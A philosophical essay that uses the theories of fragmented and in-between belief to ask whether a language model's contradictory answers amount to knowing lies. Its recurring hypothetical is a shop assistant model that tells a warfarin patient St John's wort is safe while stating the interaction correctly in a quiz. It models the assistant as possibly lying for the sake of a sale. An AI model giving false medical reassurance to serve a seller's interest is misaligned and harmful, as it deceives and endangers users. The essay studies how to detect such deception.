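# Fragmented and In-Between Belief as Models for Inconsistent AI Answers

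## The step from contradictory answers to knowing falsehood

Philosophers use the ideas of fragmented belief and in-between belief to explain how people can contradict themselves without lying. The first idea is that one mind can keep its information in separate bodies, each of which guides only some of what the person does. The second is that a person can be in a state where it is not quite right to say either that she believes something or that she does not. Both ideas bear on language models, the programs behind chat assistants, because these models sometimes affirm a statement in one setting and deny it in another. Such a contradiction does not by itself show that the model knew its false answer was false.

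In a hypothetical case, a shop that sells herbal supplements runs a chat assistant on a language model. A customer who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, asks whether she can add St John's wort, a herb people take for depression. The assistant tells her that the two are safe together. Someone then quizzes the same model on pharmacology, including how St John's wort affects a patient on warfarin. The model answers that the herb weakens the drug's effect.

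The quiz answer is correct. Mayo Clinic's *St. John's wort* warns that the herb might make warfarin work less well. According to *Updates on the Clinical Evidenced Herb-Warfarin Interactions*, the Swedish Medical Products Agency received seven reports of warfarin having a reduced effect in 1998 and 1999. In a randomised study of 12 healthy people, two weeks of St John's wort lowered the body's exposure to a single dose of warfarin by about 25%.

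The customer runs the same risk whether or not the assistant knew this, but its knowledge affects how we judge the answer and what anyone can do about it. If the assistant made a mistake, its developers need to give it better information or get it to use the information it has. If it knew, teaching it more pharmacology will not help, and customers have reason to doubt its other answers too. Similarly, a salesperson who had never heard of the interaction was ignorant, perhaps negligent, but one who knew and made the sale anyway lied.

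### Five steps

To get from the two answers to a knowing falsehood, one has to accept five claims:

1. The sales answer and the quiz answer concern the same proposition.
2. Both answers come from one believer.
3. That believer held the sales answer to be false.
4. The believer had this information available when giving the sales answer.
5. The believer gave the sales answer against that information.

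The two answers may not affirm and deny a single proposition. "Safe with warfarin" does not directly deny "weakens warfarin", because a speaker who thought a 25% drop harmless could consistently say both. The questioner can avoid this problem by asking the same question in both settings, such as whether a patient on warfarin can take the herb without any risk to her treatment.

The other claims can fail too. Two pharmacists may give opposite advice without either of them lying. A student may write the textbook's answer in an exam without believing it, so a correct quiz answer does not prove that the speaker believed the opposite was false. A pharmacist who learned about the interaction years ago may not think of it when she is busy. One who does remember it may still say "safe" because she thinks the customer has stopped taking warfarin.

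Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) already use this inference in *The MASK Benchmark*, where they count a model's answer under pressure as a lie when it departs from the model's consistent answers to neutral questions.

### Proposition, belief, knowledge and lie

A proposition is what a sentence expresses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss", which express the same proposition. To believe a proposition is to take it to be true, which does not require thinking about it. Most people with a mug on their desk believe it is there without thinking about it. Beliefs also guide conduct and reasoning. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, someone who believes that it is raining will treat that as true wherever it is relevant.

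Philosophers call a belief occurrent while it is at the front of the mind, and dispositional the rest of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Harry, who thinks plaid ties are hideous. He rarely thinks about this, but he believes it all along, and the belief becomes occurrent when something reminds him of it. A speaker can therefore believe dispositionally that a herb is dangerous without that belief affecting what she is saying.

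Belief also comes in degrees, usually measured from 0 (certain that a proposition is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). Someone who thinks a restaurant is three times more likely to be open than closed has a degree of belief of 0.75 that it is open. She should pay no more than 75 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is open and nothing otherwise. A speaker who flatly calls the herb safe when her degree of belief that it is safe is 0.5 claims too much, but she does not say something she believes to be false. A high degree of belief does not always amount to belief, either. Some people find it natural to say that someone with one ticket in a fair lottery has not made up her mind that she will lose, even if her degree of belief that she will lose is 0.9999.

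Knowledge requires more than belief. On the traditional analysis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) covers in detail, a person knows a proposition if it is true, she believes it, and she is justified in believing it. If William is sure for no reason that a coin will land tails, he does not know it, even if the coin does land tails. Few philosophers now think that these three conditions are enough. A thirsty traveller who mistakes a mirage for water, and then finds real water under a rock at the same spot, had a justified true belief that water was there, but did not know it because the belief was true only by luck.

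Most philosophers still think that each condition is necessary for knowledge, although Colin Radford doubted that belief is. In his example, Albert thinks he is guessing on a history quiz, but he gives the right year for Queen Elizabeth's death and answers most of the other questions correctly. Radford concluded that Albert knows the date but does not believe it. Others deny either that Albert knows the date or that he lacks the belief. Competing readings of "knew" cause more trouble when a mind is divided.

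A knowing falsehood is a statement that the speaker knows to be false when making it. This is close to lying but not the same. Under the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a person lies when they make a statement they believe to be false to another person, intending that person to believe it. So if George says that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction and believes it, he is not lying, even if the enemy has none.

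A lie can also turn out to be true. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes the man is hiding with his cousins, but the man is actually in the cemetery. Conversely, a servant can say something he knows to be false without lying, as when he tells an unwelcome visitor "Madam is not at home" and believes the visitor will understand this as a polite refusal. In the supplement case, the inference, if it works, establishes what the assistant knew, but showing that it meant to deceive the customer would take a further argument.

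### How a language model answers

A language model calculates how likely each possible next word or part of a word is, adds one to the text, and repeats this until the answer is complete. The likelihoods depend on the model's weights and its context. The weights are a very large set of numbers that training fixes and that normally stay the same while people use the model. The context is the operator's instructions, the conversation so far and any documents supplied. Each running conversation is a separate instance with its own context. The instances in the customer conversation and in the quiz have the same weights, but neither has the other's text unless someone passes it on. Many systems pick each word by a weighted random draw, called sampling, which alone can produce different answers to the same question in the same context.

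### Why the inference looks strong

Much of the inference's appeal comes from a unified model of belief, on which one body of information guides everything a believer does at a given time. In *Fragmented Models of Belief*, the philosopher Andy Egan describes the standard versions and argues that they leave a good deal out. Some represent a person's beliefs as the set of possible worlds, or ways things could be, that the person has not ruled out. Others use a consistent set of propositions, or a function that gives each proposition a degree of belief. In every version, a single object has to explain all the behaviour that belief governs, and the beliefs in it are, in Egan's phrase, "always on".

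Suppose that the assistant is a believer of this kind and that its one body of information includes the interaction. The information is then at work in the sales chat just as it is in the quiz, and two sincere and careful answers ought to agree. They do not agree, and the unified model leaves room for three explanations:

- a change of mind, in which the body of information was different by the time of the later answer;
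- a slip, in which the speaker misread the question, chose the wrong word or, in the case of a language model, drew an unlikely one;
- an insincere answer, in which the speaker said something other than what it believed.

An investigator can test for a change of mind by asking the quiz question before and after the sales chat, and checking that nothing in between gave the speaker a reason to revise the answer. This is easier with a language model because its weights stay the same between conversations, but the investigator still has to read the context. If the shop's instructions include a leaflet that describes the herb as harmless, the sales instance had (bad) evidence that the quiz instance lacked.

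To test for a slip, she repeats both questions many times in varied wording. Chance is unlikely to produce the answer "safe" in nearly every sales chat and a mention of the interaction in nearly every quiz. If neither test supports another explanation, insincerity is the only one left.

This shows that one of the answers was insincere, but not which one. The setting gives a reason to pick the sales answer. A believer typically asserts what it believes when conditions favour sincere expression. A quiz seems to offer such conditions, whereas a shop has something to gain from saying "safe". If the belief behind the quiz answer is also true and well grounded, it is a good candidate for knowledge, and the sales answer looks like a knowing falsehood.

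Egan thinks a defender of the unified model gains very little by supposing that the single body of information is inconsistent and contains both "safe" and "not safe". It is hard to say how someone guided by contradictory information would act, but we would expect them to behave oddly everywhere. People who contradict themselves mostly act on one coherent view in some circumstances and on an opposed, equally coherent view in others. If the assistant is steadily reassuring in sales chats and steadily correct in quizzes, it fits this pattern much better than it fits general confusion.

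### Which steps the two accounts dispute

The argument by elimination needs a complete list of explanations, and its list does not cover some ordinary cases. Egan retells one that a friend reported as real. A thunderstorm cuts the power to a house, and the television goes dark in the middle of a film. The viewer decides to check email instead, walks upstairs and switches on the computer, which does not start. The viewer still believed that computers need electricity. Going upstairs was deliberate, so it was hardly a slip like a wrong word or a misread question, and there was nobody to deceive. The viewer had the information all along but did not use it when deciding to check email.

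Philosophers who favour fragmentation build a general account on cases like this. Elga and Rayo (2019) argue in *Fragmentation and information access* that to explain what someone does, we need to know both what information she has and the conditions under which she can access it, which their "access tables" list. This casts doubt on the claims that the assistant had the interaction available when it answered the customer and that it answered against that information. If whatever guided the sales answer did not include the interaction, the answer was consistent with the information then in use, even if the model could state the interaction in a quiz.

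The account of in-between belief challenges an earlier claim, that the assistant believed the sales answer was false. Eric Schwitzgebel defined the state in *In Between* (2001) and later applied it to people whose actions don't match their words. *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2010) gives the example of a person who sincerely says that all races are intellectually equal but tends to act as if her own were superior. Schwitzgebel thinks we should say neither that she believes in this equality nor that she doesn't. If the assistant was in a similar state about the interaction, it had no settled belief that the sales answer could contradict, so the question of whether the belief was available does not arise.

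Neither account disputes that the two answers concern one proposition. Whether they do depends on how the questioner words the questions. Fragmentation also presupposes a single believer, since the fragments must belong to the same mind. That assumption is open to question for a language model on other grounds, because the instance in the shop and the instance in the quiz share weights but not contexts.

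## Belief divided into fragments

The philosophers David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker developed the modern idea of fragmented belief in the early 1980s. In *Logic for Equivocators*, Lewis (1982) gave the example of his own muddle about the geography of Princeton. He had thought that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant to within 20 degrees, so the three beliefs could not all be true.

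Lewis denied that he had believed all three together. He thought his beliefs were broken into overlapping fragments, and different fragments were active in different situations. One contained the belief about the street, another the belief about the railway, and both contained the belief that the two were parallel. When he eventually brought the fragments together, he decided that the street and the railway both ran roughly northeast–southwest.

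### One picture here, another there

Egan describes how someone with these beliefs might behave. If you ask him which way is north, he points across the street when he is walking along Nassau Street, but along the tracks when he is on the train. In either place he says that the street and the tracks are parallel, and he walks at right angles to them to get from one to the other.

On the street, the man acts on one consistent picture of Princeton, and on the train he acts on another. He doesn't choose directions at random or turn to exotic geometries to reconcile his beliefs. As with the assistant, a single inconsistent body of belief would not explain this behaviour.

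An example from Elga and Rayo raises the same problem for the inconsistent model. A witness to a crime confidently picks men with thin, bearded faces out of line-ups, but with a police artist she confidently produces a sketch of a fat man with no beard. A second witness does the reverse. "She believes that he had a beard and also that he didn't" is equally true of both witnesses, although they will pick opposite kinds of men at the next line-up. Calling them uncertain is no better, because neither hesitates.

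Frank Ramsey described belief as a "map by which we steer", and Egan explains the alternative using Seth Yalcin's suggestion that we replace the map with an atlas. Each map in the atlas is consistent, but the maps can conflict with each other, and we steer by different ones at different times. The formal version replaces the single set of possible worlds with a set of such sets. Lewis has two sets, one in which the street and the tracks both run east–west in every world, and another in which they both run north–south. The street and the tracks are parallel in every world of both sets, so he acts on that belief in every situation.

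The atlas alone is not enough to predict behaviour. A man who used the east–west map on the train and the north–south map on the street would have the same atlas as Lewis but point in different directions. A fragmented model therefore has to specify both what is on each map and which map guides which behaviour.

A fragmented believer also doesn't have to keep changing his mind. In *Inquiry* (1984), Stalnaker thought that a person could be in two stable belief states at the same time, each of which shows itself in a different kind of situation. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing*, a paper critical of the account, quotes the passage. On this view, Lewis had both maps all along, even when he was at home and needed neither.

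### Recognition, recall and a chess player

Fragments can differ without contradicting each other, because one may lack information that another contains. In one of Egan's examples, Lucille can't name the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music*, but when asked whether it was Gretl, she says "Yes, of course." Both questions call for the same information. No single degree of belief that the child was called Gretl explains both responses, since a low degree would explain only the first and a high degree only the second.

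The television viewer who went upstairs to check email during a power cut had the same sort of trouble with a decision. When the computer failed to start, he would have slapped his forehead, as people do when they overlook something they already knew. Egan suggests that the news of the power cut reached the fragment that dealt with the television but not the one that dealt with the computer. If every fragment took in everything a person learned, the fragments would grow more alike, and it would be hard to explain how anyone became fragmented. A full model therefore also has to specify which evidence reaches which fragment. In the supplement shop's case, correcting the assistant in one setting might leave it just as wrong in the other.

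More than one fragment can be active at a time, as Stalnaker's example of a chess player, retold by Egan, shows. Ron plays shrewdly and consistently well, and the best explanation is that he has a rich set of sound beliefs about strategy. But he is terrible at putting strategy into words, and while playing expert chess he gives his classmates sincere but awful advice about their own games. If one fragment governed everything he did at that moment, his moves and his advice would be equally good or equally bad.

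Most cyclists are in Ron's position, according to Elga and Rayo. To turn right on a bicycle, you typically start by steering left. Competent cyclists do this without difficulty, but most say the opposite when they explain how to ride.

This makes it harder to catch a liar. Suppose the shop's assistant fills in an order form during the sales chat and correctly enters "may interact with warfarin" in the notes, while telling the customer that the combination is safe. The form doesn't prove that the assistant had the information when it answered her, because filling in a form and chatting to a customer are different tasks and could draw on different fragments, as Ron's moves and his advice do.

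### Access tables

Elga and Rayo's access tables are a more exact version of the atlas. Each row pairs an elicitation condition with the information available to the person under that condition. An elicitation condition is a choice situation, such as being asked a particular kind of question or having to do a particular task.

In their example, Jack's neighbour Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H. If you ask Jack how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately says that she is the person in 23-H, but if you ask who lives in 23-H, he groans and scratches his head. His table has the information in the row for questions that give a name and ask for an apartment, but not in the row for questions that give an apartment and ask for a name. Similarly, hackers in the early 1980s prized reverse phone books, which contained the same entries as ordinary phone books but listed them by number, so a hacker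 who had only a number could find the name at once.

Elga and Rayo use some ordinary words in special ways. "Information" can be false, so a table can record that a person is misinformed under one condition and well informed under another. "Accessible" means immediately available, whether or not the person stored the information in advance. Similarly, a bookseller who prints copies quickly on demand can serve customers as well as one with a full warehouse.

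They also leave open what mechanism links a piece of information to a condition, because they want to compare minds that are built very differently. Their example is a bar full of aliens. This neutrality is useful for language models because we can write an access table for an assistant without claiming that its weights contain separate compartments, one for shops and one for exams.

Elga and Rayo prefer to say that a person believes something when her access table as a whole predicts enough of the behaviour that people expect from a believer. They reject the view that she believes whatever appears on at least one row. They take their test from Schwitzgebel, who describes divided minds without using fragments. An access table can therefore show that the assistant has the information about warfarin when it answers a quiz, without settling whether it believes that the herb is dangerous.

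### A separate set of probabilities for each condition

A table that lists facts only as available or unavailable can't represent someone who is 80% sure of something. In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Elga and Rayo (2021) replace the information on each row with a credence function, which assigns a degree of belief to every proposition. They made this change because of a problem in decision theory.

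Professor Moriarty will set off a bomb unless John Watson solves a hard logic puzzle by noon. Seconds before noon, Watson notices that Moriarty has left the answer on a note within easy reach. It should obviously be rational for him to look. Yet standard decision theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1, so it treats Watson as already certain of the answer and gives him no reason to make the effort.

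We can't fix this by dropping the requirement that degrees of belief respect logic, because Watson could then think it more likely to be sunny and windy than to be sunny. Requiring him to respect only obvious entailments doesn't work either. Under that rule, if A obviously entails B, his degree of belief in B must be at least as high as in A. If each line of a proof obviously follows from the one before, his degrees of belief q must satisfy q(A₁) ≤ q(A₂) ≤ … ≤ q(Aₙ), so q(A₁) ≤ q(Aₙ). He therefore has to respect the entailment from the first line to the last, however long and difficult the proof.

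If Watson has several credence functions, he can respect each obvious step in the condition where he is attending to it, without combining them all in any one condition. Under Elga and Rayo's rule for action, a person should do what has the highest expected utility according to the credence function for her current condition. An action's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible results, each weighted by how likely it is. For someone whose table has only one row, the rule is the same as ordinary decision theory.

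Elga and Rayo illustrate the theory with a crossword. A solver can't complete an English word ending in MT, although she knows the word "dreamt" and can spell it. In the condition where she is staring at the blanks, her credence function gives a low probability to the information she needs. This doesn't mean she has little confidence that "dreamt" is a word, since she would immediately say that it is if you asked. In Elga and Rayo's view, confidence, belief and knowledge depend on the whole table, so a low number in one row does not amount to low confidence.

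### Two tables with the same answers

We can write an access table for the supplement case. Suppose someone asks in both settings whether St John's wort weakens the effect of warfarin, and the assistant has to answer yes or no. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Elicitation condition | Credence that the herb weakens warfarin | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacology quiz | 0.95 | Yes |
| Sales chat | 0.2 | No |

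Suppose also that the assistant cares only about being right, so a true answer is worth 1 to it and a false answer 0. In the quiz, "yes" has an expected value of 0.95 and "no" 0.05. In the sales chat, "yes" has an expected value of 0.2 and "no" 0.8. The assistant gives the more likely answer each time and contradicts itself without trying to mislead anybody. Whether the 0.95 in the quiz row means that it knew the truth during the sales chat is a separate question.

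An assistant like this can still deserve criticism. Egan (2021), in *Comments on Elga and Rayo*, points out that when we apply the rule for action, we judge people only by the information they bring to bear. If he forgets his promise to collect the children from school, carrying on with his work may be the best choice given what he has in mind, but he ought to have had the promise in mind. The same criticism applies to the sales assistant. Dividing information can be useful, and Egan notes that he doesn't need his beliefs about New Brunswick while driving around Baltimore. But the division in the shop is a bad one, because it removes the pharmacology from the conversation in which a patient needs it.

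Now suppose that the assistant is a liar, with the same degree of belief in both settings.

| Elicitation condition | Credence that the herb weakens warfarin | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacology quiz | 0.95 | Yes |
| Sales chat | 0.95 | No |

The answers are the same as before. The liar says "no" in the sales chat because it also values a sale. If a sale adds value s, and only "no" leads to one, then "no" is worth 0.05 + s and "yes" is worth 0.95, so it lies whenever s is above 0.9. No sale is at stake in the quiz, so it tells the truth there.

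More generally, let p be the assistant's credence in the interaction during the sales chat. It will say "no" whenever (1 − p) + s is greater than p, or equivalently when s is greater than 2p − 1. Many combinations of p and s satisfy this condition. With p at 0.2, the assistant would say "no" even if it gained nothing from a sale. With p at 0.6 and s at 0.3, it thinks the interaction is a little more likely than not but says "no" because of the possible sale, so its answer falls between an innocent mistake and a flat lie. The two answers rule out some combinations of belief and motive, but we cannot tell from them which of the remaining ones is correct.

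We can separate the two tables by removing the assistant's motive to make a sale. If the shop, the customer and the question stay the same but the assistant gains nothing from a sale, the liar will start to warn customers, while the fragmented assistant will still call the combination safe because its credence of 0.2 hasn't changed.

### A table that fits anything

A defender of the fragmented model can easily escape this test. If the assistant does start to warn customers, the defender can say that a chat with a sale at stake and a chat without one are two different elicitation conditions, and give each its own row, with a credence of 0.2 for the first and 0.95 for the second. The model then fits the new answers as well as it fitted the old ones.

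This escape would excuse every liar. A car dealer tells buyers that an engine is sound and tells his mechanic it is about to fail. We could give him one row for buyers, on which he thinks the engine is sound, and another for mechanics. If we can add a row whenever someone says something false, nobody ever contradicts the information available to them at the time.

Elga and Rayo themselves warn that if we divide elicitation conditions too finely, an access table may become a mere list of very specific dispositions and explain nothing. Egan says in his comments that some way of pairing information with situations will always match what a person does. Even more ways will match if the person's values can also vary from row to row, as Elga and Rayo allow. In his chapter on fragmented models, Egan says that what should limit the number of fragments is an urgent open question, and he reports two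 kinds of answer.

The first kind is based on architecture. Bendana and Mandelbaum require the fragments in the model to match, in some meaningful way, how a mind stores and uses its representations, so psychological evidence has to support each division. For a language model, researchers would have to examine its internal workings. If they found that the warfarin information was active during the sales chat and affected what the assistant wrote, a credence of 0.2 on that row would be hard to defend, whatever the assistant told the customer.

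Elga and Rayo rely on interpretation instead. They want the conditions fine enough to capture as much of a person's rational behaviour as possible, but coarse enough to describe it reasonably systematically. They leave open whether each person has one true table or only more and less useful ones.

In the supplement case, a row for sales chats would meet both demands if the assistant overlooked drug interactions for all kinds of products, in all kinds of wording, whether or not the shop made money. We could then use the row to predict the assistant's answers to new questions. But if we had to split the row into chats with and without a sale at stake, and then split it again by how much each sale was worth, the liar's table would describe the same behaviour with far fewer parts. It needs only a single credence of 0.95 and a preference for sales, and its advantage grows the more closely the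 false answers follow the money.

Neither limit is easy to apply. Nobody has a measure of how systematic a table has to be to satisfy the interpretive limit, so reasonable people could disagree about where it falls. But an investigator can apply it using only the assistant's answers, provided that she varies the motive and the setting separately. The architectural limit gives a firmer answer, but it requires evidence about the inside of a mind, and a theorist who relies on it is less free to compare very different minds.

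### Reaching information or processing it

Another objection is that fragmentation misdescribes what goes wrong. Perhaps the active fragment contains the information, but the thinker has not yet done the work needed to use it.

The objection relies on each fragment being consistent and logically complete. Bjerring and Tang (2023), in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, prove that if a single fragment contains some premises and the rules of inference needed to derive a conclusion from them, it also contains the conclusion, however long the derivation. But a student could have all the axioms and rules in front of her and still fail to see a difficult theorem. The fragmented model implies that either she knows the theorem or her axioms and rules are in different fragments, even while she is concentrating on them all.

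In *Logical omniscience*, Schwarz gives an example in which he makes a chess move that lets his opponent checkmate him in two moves. He already knew each step of the sequence, including where the bishop could go and how he would have to respond. Schwarz agrees that he failed to access what he knew rather than lacking the knowledge, but he thinks fragmentation is too crude to describe this failure. People in his position can often combine two or three facts but fail when they need to combine seven or eight. They may also have information stored in a form that is hard to convert into the one they need.

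*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* develops these complaints into a rival account using some simple machines. The first, from Stalnaker, takes in two whole numbers. One component registers whether the first number is odd or even, and another does the same for the second. Together, the two components determine whether the sum is odd or even, but nothing the machine does depends on the sum until an engineer adds a third component that compares the other two.

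Another machine tests whether one logical formula entails another by trying to transform the first into the second within a time limit. It can complete either of two short steps, but runs out of time when it has to do both. We can explain this failure by the machine's limited processing power, without dividing its information into fragments.

On this account, a system has access to information, in a certain condition and for a certain kind of behaviour, if it is disposed to make that behaviour depend on the information. An access table records roughly this. Theorists disagree about why access fails. A fragmentation theorist would say the information is missing from the belief state that guides the behaviour, while a processing theorist would say the system hasn't carried out the operations needed to use the information it has.

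The paper applies this to Lewis. If one fragment contained the beliefs that Nassau Street ran east–west and that the railway was parallel to it, that fragment also contained the consequence that the railway did not run north–south. There should then have been some situation in which Lewis acted on that consequence, but the paper suggests that there may have been none. He may never have drawn the conclusion. This is a guess about Lewis, and Egan's fuller version of the story makes it less convincing. In that version, Lewis stands on Nassau Street ready to point out that the tracks run parallel to it, which comes close to acting on that consequence. The paper does not offer a processing account of any human mind, and says that such an account would need empirical support.

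Suppose that during the sales chat in the supplement case, the assistant has available the facts that St John's wort speeds up the breakdown of certain drugs and that warfarin is one of them. On the processing view, it could miss the danger by failing to combine these facts. But an unfinished inference would more naturally lead to "I don't know" than to a confident "no", so something else, such as a habit of reassuring customers, has to supply the false answer. Fragmentation explains the false answer more easily, since the active fragment can itself contain the information that St John's wort and warfarin are safe together.

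The two views make different predictions about a model that gets a question wrong when it answers at once but right after reasoning. In a language model, reasoning is text that the model writes before its answer, and users of some models can switch it on and off. Elga and Rayo describe how thinking can change an access table. In their example, Moriarty offers Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if a very complicated sentence is true. The sentence is a contradiction, but Watson doesn't see this at first. As he shifts his attention from one part of the sentence to another, each shift puts him in a new condition where a further piece of logic is obvious. That piece of logic is added to every row of his table, and by the end he is certain that the sentence is false and turns down the bet. Egan thinks it is too demanding to require that the new information reach every row, since it only has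 to reach the row that guides Watson's decision about the bet.

If the assistant has trouble reaching the information, the content of the reasoning should matter most. Text about herbs and drug metabolism would make its situation more like the quiz. A short list of related facts should help even if the assistant did no reasoning, while meaningless text should help little. If the assistant has trouble processing the information, extra computation should help even when the text is meaningless, and questions that require several steps should benefit most.

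*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that bear on both sets of predictions. The researchers asked three models from 2025 two sets of factual questions with reasoning switched on and off, so the weights were the same in both cases. Most questions asked for a single fact and required no deduction. The researchers sampled up to 100 answers to each question and checked whether any was correct. Reasoning raised the success rate for every model on both question sets, and in some cases nearly doubled it.

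To test whether content mattered, they replaced the reasoning of one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the sentence "Let me think." repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy on a single attempt still rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so some of the gain came from the extra length. Beyond a certain length, more filler either didn't help or made the results worse, and filler never matched real reasoning.

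They then took the related facts that the model had recalled in its reasoning, removed any that gave the answer away, and gave the rest to the model as a short list with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the improvement. When the model recalled false facts, its reasoning was substantially more likely to end in a wrong answer.

The results support the access view more than the processing view. Most of the benefit came from having the right related facts in the context, much as hearing the name Gretl helps Lucille. Questions labelled as requiring several steps or some reasoning did not gain more than simple ones, although there were too few of them for a firm comparison. The benefit from filler is harder to interpret. Extra computation helps, as a processing theorist would expect, but Gekhman and colleagues think that the model uses it to retrieve facts that are hard to reach.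 Finding information takes processing too, so both explanations can be true of the same failure.

These experiments concern facts that a model fails to recall, so the findings may not apply to a model that consistently says "safe" in one setting and "unsafe" in another. Still, they show that a correct answer after reasoning is weak evidence about what was available to the model when it answered immediately. In the liar's table, the liar already has a credence of 0.95 during the sales chat, so more time to recall its pharmacology should not change its answer while the sale is still at stake.

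## Evidence that people hold contradictory beliefs

Lewis's inconsistent beliefs about the layout of Princeton and the trip upstairs during the power cut are anecdotes, and Elga and Rayo's witnesses to a crime are imaginary. Psychologists have run experiments on contradictory answers, but such answers may not reveal contradictory beliefs. A volunteer may have changed her mind between the questions, guessed at one of them or misread it. The same doubts arise when a language model contradicts itself.

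Even if we can rule these out, a person's inconsistent answers don't show that her memory contained inconsistent information, because she may have worked out one of the answers on the spot. And a memory can contain inconsistent information without being divided into parts that a person switches between in response to cues. As a theory of how memory works, fragmentation requires both the inconsistent information and the division into parts.

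### Do whales have hair?

Sommer and Lombrozo (2025), in *Do Whales Have Hair?*, explain why some well-known findings don't settle whether people hold contradictory beliefs. People asked twice to estimate what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States tend to give different figures, but these are guesses rather than beliefs. In surveys, people who agreed more that Princess Diana was murdered also tended to agree more that she faked her own death, but later work found that almost all of this correlation came from people who rejected both theories.

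Sommer and Lombrozo looked for cases that met stricter conditions: the person has no chance to learn anything between her answers, the answers plausibly express beliefs, and she accepts that they are inconsistent. They ran two preregistered experiments.

In the first, 500 adults in the United States each answered one of four sets of three multiple-choice questions. One set asked whether whales have hair, whether they are mammals and whether all mammals have hair. The answers "no", "yes" and "yes" contradict each other. Another set asked in which month officials certify the US presidential vote, on what date in 2021 protesters stormed the Capitol, and what official event was taking place then.

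Some participants saw the questions in this order, which the researchers call opaque. Others saw them in reverse, so they had just thought about mammals and hair before the question about whales. In the opaque order, 20.5% gave inconsistent answers, compared with 8% in the reverse order. Many of the remaining participants were wrong or unsure, so only 27% in the opaque order and 39% in the reverse order gave answers that were both consistent and correct.

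The study took about three minutes and gave participants no new information between questions, which makes a change of mind unlikely. Every question offered the answer "I don't know" to discourage guessing. If participants chose it, the researchers counted them as consistent, even when they said that all mammals have hair and that whales are mammals but didn't know whether whales have hair.

Participants then saw all three questions with their answers and could ask to change any of them. Those who had contradicted themselves were much more likely to ask for a change. Of everyone who asked, about 70% chose to change an answer that was causing an inconsistency. They didn't have to give a new answer, so we can't be sure that the change would have removed the contradiction.

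The second experiment tested whether participants had misread the questions. Each of its 274 participants answered one set like those above, in the opaque order, and one set designed to be ambiguous. One ambiguous set asked whether all ducks lay eggs, whether male ducks lay eggs and whether male ducks are ducks. Someone who answers "yes", "no" and "yes" probably took the first question to be about species of duck, and so doesn't hold contradictory beliefs.

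On the ordinary sets, 21.9% of answers were inconsistent, almost the same as before, compared with 37.7% on the ambiguous sets. The researchers then asked participants whether they had answered wrongly or interpreted the questions differently than intended. Of those who were inconsistent on an ambiguous set, 8% blamed their answers and 87% blamed their interpretation. For the ordinary sets, the figures were 42% and 56%.

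More than half of the people who contradicted themselves on an ordinary set therefore attributed it to interpretation. Some may have been saving face, but others may have been right, since "has hair" could mean "has a visible coat". Sommer and Lombrozo's strictest estimate includes only participants who gave inconsistent answers, chose to revise them and said that an answer had been wrong. They were 8% of the sample. The researchers call this figure highly conservative, but it could still include some people who guessed, because they would also say their answer was wrong.

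Sommer and Lombrozo believe that this is the first systematic demonstration that people hold inconsistent beliefs at the same time. They also think such inconsistency needs no special explanation. Nobody has an ideological stake in whether whales have hair, and checking all of one's beliefs for consistency would take far too much computation. The three whale answers conflict only when taken together, so a full check would have to cover larger combinations of beliefs as well as pairs, and 100 beliefs have about 10³⁰ combinations. On this view, people remove a contradiction only when the beliefs behind it come to mind together.

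The experiments show that people give inconsistent answers even when they have neither misread the question nor changed their minds. It is less clear what they had in memory beforehand. A participant who had never thought about whether whales have hair might have pictured a smooth grey animal and answered "no". In that case, she formed the belief that whales are hairless only when she was asked. An access table doesn't record whether information was stored in advance, so this possibility makes little difference to it, but it matters a good deal to a theory of storage.

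### Falsehoods that survive correction

Experiments on misinformation provide better evidence about storage, because the researchers supply the conflicting information themselves. *The Fragmentation of Belief* (Bendaña and Mandelbaum, 2021) draws on a study by Johnson and Seifert (1994) in which participants read 13 messages about a warehouse fire. The fifth message said that cans of oil paint and gas cylinders had been in the room where the fire started. The next message corrected this, saying the room had contained neither. After ten minutes on an unrelated task, participants answered questions about the fire.

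Ninety percent of participants who read the correction still referred to the paint or gas. When asked why the fire spread so quickly, one replied, "Oil fires are hard to put out." Yet over 90% recalled the correction when the researchers asked about it directly. Bendaña and Mandelbaum conclude that participants believed both the original report and its correction, and that the type of question determined which belief they used. They used the original report to answer questions about causes.

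This conclusion assumes that people believe whatever they rely on when they reason about what actually happened. That is doubtful for some of the questions. One asked for "the possible cause of the toxic fumes", and a participant with no other explanation could suggest burning paint without believing it was the cause. But the results show that the discredited report stayed in memory alongside the correction and continued to influence answers.

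In another study that Bendaña and Mandelbaum describe, participants thought about how firefighting might be connected with a person's attitude to risk, and came to believe in a connection. They then saw, understood and accepted data that contradicted this belief. When asked about particular cases, they still relied on the belief, but when asked about firefighters in general, they relied on the data. This study is closer to the supplement case than the whale experiments are, because participants' answers depended on the kind of question.

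People can also accept a falsehood they know enough to correct. Fazio and colleagues (2015) had participants read statements such as "A sari is the name of the short pleated skirt worn by Scots". Reading a statement once made participants more likely to believe it later, even if they could correctly name the skirt when asked. On a true/false test, participants marked as true about half of the falsehoods that contradicted what they knew, after a single repetition.

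Random guessing would also produce a score of half, so many of these participants may have been unsure rather than convinced. But someone who had used her knowledge of kilts would not have needed to guess. As in Egan's example of Lucille and *The Sound of Music*, the form of the question affected whether people used what they knew. Unlike Lucille, who only failed to recall a name, these participants endorsed something false.

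### Does memory have compartments?

Access tables don't specify the underlying mechanism, but Bendaña and Mandelbaum propose one. They think memory consists of many separate data structures, which a person can open independently. When beliefs within one structure contradict each other, a process removes the contradiction, but a contradiction between two structures can remain as long as they are not open at the same time. New information normally changes one structure at a time, and several structures can contain copies of the same belief.

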